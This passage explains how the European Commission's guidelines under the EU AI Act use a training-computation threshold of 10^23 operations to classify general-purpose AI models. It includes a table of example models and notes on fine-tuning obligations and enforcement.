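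The Commission chose computation because it combines the number of weights and the amount of data in one figure that companies can estimate fairly easily. The threshold is typical of a model with a billion weights and a large training set. By a common estimate of six operations per weight per token, such a model would reach it after training on about 17 trillion tokens. The Commission accepts that computation is an imperfect proxy for generality, so its general-purpose category excludes models above the threshold that can do only a narrow set of tasks well and includes unusually versatile models below it.

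The guidelines apply this to several models, each trained with 10²⁴ operations, ten times the threshold:

| What the model learned | Meets the rule of thumb? | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| A broad range of text | Yes | Probably |
| Transcribing speech | Yes | No, if it does only this well |
| Making music from text prompts | Yes | No, if it does only this well |
| Playing chess or video games | No | No |
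| Modelling the weather | No | No |

The chess and weather models do not meet the rule of thumb because they do not generate language, images or video from text. The speech model meets it, since a transcript is text, but the Commission would still exclude it because it can do little else. A transcriber and a chatbot could have the same architecture and amount of training, but only the chatbot would be general-purpose, because the classification depends on what the trained model can do.

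According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that fine-tunes someone else's general-purpose model takes on a provider's obligations only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the original training computation. Fine-tuning a specialist model usually takes far less.

The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine providers. But the guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's late-July update, gives the same threshold of 10²³ operations. The Commission considers it unfeasible to list precisely which tasks would make a model general-purpose, so it will have to judge borderline models case by case.
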